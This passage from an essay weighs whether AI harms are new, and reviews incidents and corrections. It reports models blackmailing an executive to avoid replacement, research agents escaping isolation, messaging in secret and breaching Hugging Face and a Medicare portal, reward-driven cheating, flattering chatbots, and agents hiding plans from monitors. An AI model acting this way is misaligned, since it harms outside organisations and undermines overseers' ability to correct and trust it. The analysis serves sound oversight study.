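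But decisions that nobody specified aren't new either. No trader intends a market crash, and a bureaucracy can ruin someone's life even when every official follows the rules. So we can't tell from either label whether a particular problem is new. The cultural comparison should fit best when a model mainly processes information, and the agent comparison when it acts.

### Job loss

When AT&T replaced its telephone operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940, it eliminated one of the most common jobs for young American women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later generations of young women were about as likely to have work, because they became secretaries or waitresses instead. But the women who had already been operators were more likely to have lower-paid work or none ten years later.

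The best evidence that AI is having a similar effect also concerns young people. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since late 2022. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement.

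Critics suspect other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists found in the original paper that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and when they compared workers within the same firm. The comparison within firms rules out shocks that hit everyone at a firm equally, but not a general reluctance to hire beginners for desk jobs.

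Other studies found little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. By 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and the researchers could rule out an average change of more than about 2 per cent. These results are compatible with the Stanford ones because beginners are a small share of all workers, and a firm that stops hiring them leaves everyone else's pay unchanged.

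So far this is an old problem. Unemployment insurance, retraining and the growth of other jobs can reduce the harm, though they did little for the handloom weavers. It may not be unusually fast either, since telephone operators lost their jobs abruptly whenever a city changed over to mechanical switches. It would become a new kind of problem if AI could also do the jobs that displaced people would normally move into, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. To find out, economists need to follow the young people who didn't get those first jobs. If most are in comparable work five years later, AI's effect resembles that of the telephone switch. If they aren't, and employment is falling in occupation after occupation, displaced people no longer have the other work that the old remedies depend on.

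### Forgery and misinformation

Political deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio made with AI, have an obvious precedent in forged documents and doctored photographs, which have misled people for as long as documents and photographs have existed. Four days before the British general election of 1924, for example, the *Daily Mail* published a letter, almost certainly forged, in which a Soviet official appeared to urge British communists to prepare for revolution.

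AI-made fakes have also affected elections less than many people expected. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from elections in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive, such as a candidate's speech translated with AI. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. The sample contains only cases that somebody noticed and recorded, so it may miss the best forgeries. But a false story also needs people who want to believe it, and making forgeries cheaper doesn't create those people.

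Impersonation has changed more. Recognising the voice of a relative or colleague used to be a fairly safe way to identify them on the phone. In an experiment that Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid published in 2025, listeners who heard a real voice and an AI copy of it judged the two to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. When listeners judged single clips, they identified the copies as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance director, were fakes.

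AI also produces falsehoods that nobody intended. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, checked about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants had given to questions about the news. They found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with the sources. The historian Xiaochang Li argues in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology) that such faults come from the method itself, since a language model predicts likely words without any knowledge of what they describe. She traces the method to speech research at IBM in the 1970s, when researchers stopped trying to imitate human understanding and trained a system on about 100 million words. Her argument explains why errors occur but not how common they must be, and developers have reduced them by connecting models to search engines and training them to express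 uncertainty.

Forged political content is therefore an old problem, though the forgeries are now cheaper to produce. Live impersonation has changed enough that people need a different way to check identity. A clerk who receives an urgent request, for example, can hang up and call the finance director on a number he already has. If fraud kept growing at companies that insist on this, the problem would look much less familiar. Political forgery would no longer look like an old problem if researchers showed that AI fakes had moved votes in a real election by more than ordinary propaganda does.

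### Biased decisions

In the late 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to screen applicants. Its author adjusted it until it agreed with the human selectors at least 90 per cent of the time. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that the program marked down women and people with non-European names, so that as many as 60 applicants a year may have unfairly missed an interview. The program had copied the selectors' prejudice, and machine learning can do the same without anyone writing the rule down.

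Current language models are biased, but not obviously more than people are. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) gave five language models about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. The models scored women slightly higher than equally qualified men, and black men lower. These differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Distinctively black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. The studies measure different outcomes, so the comparison is only approximate.

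Employers that use AI in hiring often say that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard in 2025 by asking 528 people to choose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate, but they followed severely biased recommendations up to about 90 per cent of the time. They were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake, but the result is a reason not to rely on human review alone.

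Existing discrimination law can apply to hiring software. A man sued Workday, a hiring software company, saying it had screened him out because of his age, and in 2025 an American judge let him pursue the claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Software is also easier to examine than a manager in one respect, because an auditor can change only the name on an application and run it again a thousand times. But the auditor needs access to the software, which companies seldom give voluntarily.

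AI problems may become new in kind when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose a qualified applicant approaches ten employers, and each has a recruiter who independently has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. The chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same judgment each time, the chance is 30 per cent. Competition normally limits the damage from one bad employer because the applicant can try another, but it would not do so if every employer used the same model.

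Nobody has shown that employers who buy AI hiring software from the same supplier reject the same qualified people on a large scale, so for now biased decisions count as an old problem. That could change if an audit of real applications found that these employers reject the same qualified people far more often than employers who don't share a supplier.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI's persuasiveness with that of 56 expert debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted to choose the policy positions they expected to argue best. The researchers paid them to prepare, for about eight hours on average, and gave them bonuses for success.

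The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

AI seems to persuade people in ordinary ways. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and that tailoring the message to the individual added little. The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Human campaigners have also used large numbers of claims, tailored messages and inaccurate information.

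The change is in the cost. Based on the payments reported in the 2026 study, each debater earned about £240 for preparation and £159 in bonuses for roughly 19 conversations, or about £21 a conversation before any prizes. At that rate, persuading a million people one at a time would cost £21 million and occupy the study's 56 debaters for years. An AI model can hold a million conversations at once for a tiny fraction of the price.

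Private conversations also weaken a familiar means of correction. When a politician lies in a television advertisement, opponents can see it and reply, but they can't see what a chatbot tells a voter in private. If somebody has arranged for the chatbot to mislead voters, this is an example of what Moor called invisible abuse. However, the company that runs the chatbot can read the conversations, and a law could require it to keep records and let outsiders inspect a sample. The correction test therefore doesn't show that persuasion by AI is a new kind of problem.

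The experiments may exaggerate the effect outside the laboratory. Participants had agreed to a conversation, and most people don't discuss policy with a campaign's chatbot. Human persuaders also lose their voice, face and presence when they can only use text. And if rival campaigns all use AI, some of their efforts will cancel out. AI has clearly crossed the threshold in its ability to persuade, but not yet in its effect on public opinion. Stronger evidence of that effect would be a field experiment in which people who met a persuasive model in ordinary life still held different views, or voted differently, months later. If the effect were as small as that of most political advertising, persuasion by AI would be a cheaper version of something societies already live with.

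### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew how it worked, but after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. A decade earlier, the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl had described viewers who felt they personally knew television hosts.

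Neither ELIZA nor television is a complete precedent for companion chatbots. ELIZA is a computer program, and Maner's test requires a precedent that doesn't involve computers. A television host can't answer the viewer. A friend can, but also gets tired, disagrees and has other friends. A companion chatbot answers at any hour, remembers what the user said last week and has no needs of its own, and the company behind it may earn more the longer the user stays. Intuitions about television and friendship therefore don't transfer well to chatbots. Of the information problems, this one is the most plausible candidate for having no precedent under Maner's test.

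Evidence of harm is weaker than evidence of attachment. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. These assignments made less difference than how much people chose to use ChatGPT. Those who used it most ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so some people may have used it more because they were lonely.

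The incentives are easier to document. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 occasions when users said goodbye to one of six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app replied manipulatively, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting it. In experiments, such replies led people to write up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, and that participants preferred the flattering answers and trusted them more. Customer choice therefore rewards manipulation and flattery, as one would expect if correction is conditional.

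Societies have ways of dealing with products that people like too much. Governments set age limits for alcohol and gambling, ban some sales methods and make companies pay for injuries they could have prevented. They could in principle do the same with chatbots. The mechanism is therefore new, but existing institutions could probably handle the problem. The best test of whether television is a good enough precedent would be a longer trial that randomly assigned people to use AI companions a lot, a little or not at all. The precedent would hold if heavy use left people no lonelier, and if those who stopped missed their companions no more than they would miss a cancelled television series.

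### Agents that exceed their authority

People have always delegated work to others who sometimes did things they shouldn't have. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid unauthorised bets that lost £827 million and destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. Software has got out of control too. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that copied itself far faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. AI agents combine features of both. They can work out a series of steps that nobody specified, as Leeson did, but like the worm they can run in thousands of copies and have no career or liberty to lose.

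In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. In one version, an AI agent with access to the company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and several competitors' models did so in around 80 per cent or more. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the test does show that instructions don't reliably prevent such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later showed that agents can exceed their authority outside a fictional office.

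Much of the law on disobedient employees works by deterrence, but the threat of prison cannot deter a model. The law can still act against whoever deploys the model. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Companies can also limit an agent's access, record what it does and require approval for anything irreversible, as banks did with traders after Barings collapsed.

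This is the strongest candidate for a problem that is new in kind, but the case depends on agents more capable than those that have caused trouble so far. If an agent can hide its intentions or resist being shut down, as the fourth camp fears, access limits and records may fail even when applied carefully. Tracking serious breaches per million tasks as agents improve would test this. A falling rate under ordinary controls would mean that AI agents are a difficult new case of an old problem, like machinery or employees. If the rate rose even at companies that applied the controls properly, or if agents repeatedly defeated controls that stop skilled human intruders, the old means of correction would not be enough.

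### Novelty and difficulty

A new problem isn't necessarily harder to correct than an old one. The damage that CFCs from spray cans did to the ozone layer was a new kind of problem, but governments dealt with it in less time than London needed to deal with coal smoke. The failure at the Washington hospital had no good precedent either, but a programmer could prevent it from happening again by giving the counter more memory.

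Familiar harms can last for decades. About 1.2 million people still die on the world's roads every year, although the causes of crashes are well understood. The United States banned racial discrimination in hiring in 1964. But when Lincoln Quillian and colleagues (2017) combined 28 field experiments carried out since 1989, they found that white applicants received 36 per cent more callbacks than equally qualified black applicants, and that the gap had not narrowed in 25 years.

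Novelty mainly affects the early steps of the corrective loop. People don't measure a harm they haven't imagined, and a conceptual muddle like the one over software can delay a response while they argue about which rules apply. After that, correction depends, as it does for older problems, on whether someone can see the harm, who suffers it and whether those people have any power. With an old problem, some of the early work is already done, but people may also have got used to the harm.

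Bias against applicants, the most familiar of the six AI problems, could therefore outlast break-ins by AI agents, the least familiar. Rejected applicants rarely find out that a program was biased against them, whereas a company whose computers an agent breaks into has engineers who can trace the intrusion and lawyers who can sue.

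## How well AI problems have been corrected so far

AI companies have published the dates of several recent failures, often to the day, so anyone can check how long each step of the corrective loop took. Most of the detail on the cases below comes from OpenAI because it has written the longest accounts of its own mistakes, though it chose what to include in them.

| Case | Harm began | Detected | Disclosed | First response | Recurrence |
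|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | 27 April | Leading models still flatter users |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | By 31 August | Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach in September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September, to the government | Extra monitoring, by October | Another OpenAI agent got unauthorised internet access on 20 September |
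| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 19 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | By 16 July | The same escape on 20 September |

### The flattering chatbot

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 500 million. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

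OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users often like to hear that they are right. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch. The model did well on the company's other tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

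Withdrawing the update ended the harm but didn't remove its cause. OpenAI then promised to test for flattery, to treat doubts about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures should catch another sudden increase in flattery. They may be less effective against a gradual increase, or against the kind of flattery Myra Cheng's study found across leading models, because users still reward it.

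### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training a research model that it did not plan to release. Agents running on such models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent left a note for others on an internal server on 12 May, and that an agent had reached the internet by 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May.

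On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests of the models' hacking ability. By 8 July the agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 11 July, while looking for ways to pass their test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

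The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. Its investigators linked it to the attack on 20 July, and the company admitted responsibility the next day.

The repair of 5 July treated a symptom, because the team traced the trouble to weaknesses in a server when the cause was the behaviour of the agents using it. The leaders who handled the incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen some of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Acting on the ones from late May would have given it about six weeks to prevent the break-in.

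OpenAI later found two causes: training had rewarded agents for increasingly elaborate cheating, and the test gave them no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The company also had safeguards that it had not switched on. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the setup that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

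OpenAI's responses work at different points:

- **Barriers:** it isolated the agents more thoroughly and restricted their access to the internet. A barrier can stop an agent that misbehaves, but the agent will still misbehave if it finds a gap.
- **Monitoring:** automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and alert an engineer. For the most severe alerts, the engineer must pause the activity unless somebody can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
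- **Training:** OpenAI is rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

Only the training addresses why the agents behaved as they did. It is also the hardest to check, because an agent that has learned to stop in practice tasks may not stop in an unfamiliar one. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one.

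Anthropic and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. By the end of August, Anthropic had halted its external hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

### Two pauses and a recurrence

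*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and moved resources to safety. A source cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) said about a quarter of the engineers responsible for OpenAI's production systems switched to security work. The article, which draws on Reuters, also says employees had already warned executives and the board about weak security. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

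OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September a research model again got onto the internet, this time through a configuration error. The company contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the second restart to 1 October.

This recurrence shows that the August repairs left some gaps, but detection and response had improved more than prevention. In the summer, more than seven weeks passed between staff first seeing the problem and the order to stop the tests. In September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and began the wider pause within about a day.

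During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The company says that before it resumed training, it fixed the flaws the agents had used. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had known the error was dangerous and no new version had come out. As a result, the fix protected hardly anyone for months.

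Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. In a pilot review, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified the patches.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September. This was an anticipatory correction, and presumably an expensive one. It protects customers from a model that exceeds its instructions, but it protects everyone else less, because a model can do harm without being released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on a model that OpenAI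 had never released.

### When outsiders bear the harm

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics and opened private files containing general Medicare data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The delay in reporting it was more serious. OpenAI had logged the intrusion by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell the government, through a public email inbox. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on official emails and texts.

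The same company had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days. Customers could see the flattery and complain about it, while the people affected by the Medicare intrusion were not customers and didn't know about it. Michael Nielsen's conditions predict this pattern, but two cases can't establish it, and a stray agent is harder to find than a change in how a chatbot talks.

Outsiders found much of what OpenAI's agents had done beyond the company's own systems. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been nearly dormant for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour. Fortune (2026) described further traces,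 including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. The foundation that runs Wikipedia searched its records and found unauthorised test edits, which readers never saw, and millions of automated requests that may have contributed to an outage in May (Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026)).

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its AI agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more cases, and Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident remained the worst it had found.

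In one of these cases, agents had uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites. OpenAI could not work out whom to warn because it had separated the images from users' accounts to protect their privacy (Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*). It asked the websites to delete the images, but some stayed online for a while.

### Promises

Before these incidents, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise, and no longer committed to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later it did suspend some of its work, even with the weaker promise. But the promise no longer covers the situation in which it matters most, when a competitor is close behind.

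In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An Australian parliamentary committee has asked its government to place independent experts in leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Embedded evaluators could fix the step that failed in May and June, when some employees saw a warning sign but the people in charge of the response did not understand it. They would need access to the records, staff who will talk to them, and permission to publish what they find.

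A dispute at OpenAI shows why that permission matters. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers. One said he was told it was because of how he communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, though he considered that communication part of his job. The three say they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on confidential information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety or speaking out (The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

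### Laws

The Medicare intrusion broke no existing Australian law, HeadTopics reports. On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties. Another recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026), a rule OpenAI had told the parliamentary inquiry it would support. Two months is very quick for a government, but it has only agreed to consider the reporting rule, which would still have to be passed into law and enforced.

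Elsewhere the law has moved in both directions:

- **European Union:** since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. A law that took effect six days earlier postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.
- **New York:** the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.
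- **Illinois:** legislators have taken up the subject in a bill known as SB 315.
- **United States:** on 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Reporting deadlines address only part of the delay in the Medicare case. A 72-hour limit would have cut the 29 days between OpenAI's log entry and its email to three, but only if the incident counted as serious. That is doubtful, since the prime minister called it minor. The limit would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI knew about the incident. In Europe, the postponement means that rejected job applicants must wait 16 months longer for duties that would help them find out why a program turned them down.

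### Using AI to correct AI

If AI systems could repair one another's faults, correction might keep pace with development. The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). Two of the three work with Anthropic, whose models they used. They chose ten known faults, including flattery, deception, cheating on tasks and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, testing them and sharing the results. Each trial trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

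The agents tried to raise the model's score on three to five tests for each fault. On each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 50 per cent, but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 per cent. A method that brings no improvement on one test scores zero overall, however well it does on the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

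The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked towards only one test, their methods did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. These unequal conditions explain less of the difference in price, which was about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person.

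In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. If weaker models can reliably improve stronger ones, that would answer the worry that nobody will be able to supervise the next generation of models. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit measured the same ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

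A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. However, the monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that it did not recognise.

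All of this depends on a good test for the fault. Before April 2025 OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. The behaviour that led to Hugging Face emerged over weeks, among many agents, and a half-hour training trial scored against fixed tests might never have revealed it. Chen and colleagues expect faults of that kind to take longer to study, so they worry that alignment could improve more slowly than ability.

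*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which developers release a misaligned system believing they have fixed it. Much alignment research has no clear score, so people have to judge whether an argument or experiment is convincing. Automated researchers could produce results that look sound but share an error that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

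### Counting incidents

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and 149 in 2023. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. The count has grown by about 55 per cent a year, a rate at which it would double every 19 months.

That could mean more harm or better detection. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened in 2024 and another 1,000 in 2025. If the database recorded 23 per cent of them in the first year and 36 per cent in the second, it would show nearly the same rise although the harm had not changed. But if it recorded the same share in both years, the number of incidents rose by more than half. Even then, the risk per use may have fallen, because people used AI much more. The count also gives an embarrassing chatbot answer the same weight as a death.

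News coverage directly affects the total. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise press articles and decide whether each describes an incident. OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026) is one entry. The monitor can't include a harm that no journalist hears about. Searching old records can have the opposite effect and raise a total. The number of organisations OpenAI had warned passed 100 in September largely because it had begun such a search, and some of the incidents dated from May and June.

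By 30 October 2026, Manifold Security, which sells protection against rogue AI agents, had listed 59 public cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 per cent of cases (IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026)). The true delay is probably longer, because the list omits incidents that companies have not yet disclosed.

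Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a company finds 60 incidents in its records, outside researchers find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The company has found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60 per cent. If it has found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, of which 32 are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the most conspicuous cases, but it would still be more informative than either list alone.

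### Two readings of the record

Someone who thinks correction is working can point to its speed. OpenAI stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in less than eight weeks after the first sighting, whereas reducing lead in American petrol took 53 years from the first warning. The harm was small compared with that in almost any case in the historical table. OpenAI twice paused training and gave up a release, though no law required it to, and it caught the second escape far sooner than the first. It called the break-in a "warning shot" and changed its procedures, which is how optimists expect people to respond to a limited failure.

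The same dates can also support the view that correction is failing. OpenAI's staff saw the danger six weeks before the break-in. The first repair lasted three days, and the next set did not prevent another escape. Victims and volunteers discovered much of the harm, and companies have mostly certified their own remedies. A repair at one company also doesn't restrain agents run by others. In December 2026 the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent trying to obtain its cloud credentials, but related attacks reportedly obtained credentials at two other companies (The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026)).

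Both readings fit the record because it covers less than two years and few cases. The comparison with petrol also makes AI companies look better than they should, because lead took decades to show its effects, while a break-in can set off an alarm within days. Any slow harms of AI would not yet appear in the data. The comparison also doesn't cover systems that could hide what they do.

Several measurements over the next few years would help to separate the two:

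- **Who finds the breach first.** If correction is working, developers should discover a growing share of incidents before the victims or outside researchers do.
- **The time from the first internal sign to an effective stop.** It fell from weeks to about a day at OpenAI. It would need to stay short as agents become faster, and at companies that have not had a public scandal.
- **Repeat failures.** A new escape through a new gap is less worrying than one from a cause that the company says it has removed. Telling them apart requires companies to disclose root causes far more often than in one case out of four.
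- **Independent checks of repairs.** METR and Redwood could test whether the patches work, and publish the answer.
- **Behaviour when restraint is expensive.** OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. A company that stopped for six months while a competitor continued would be much stronger evidence that correction can survive competition.
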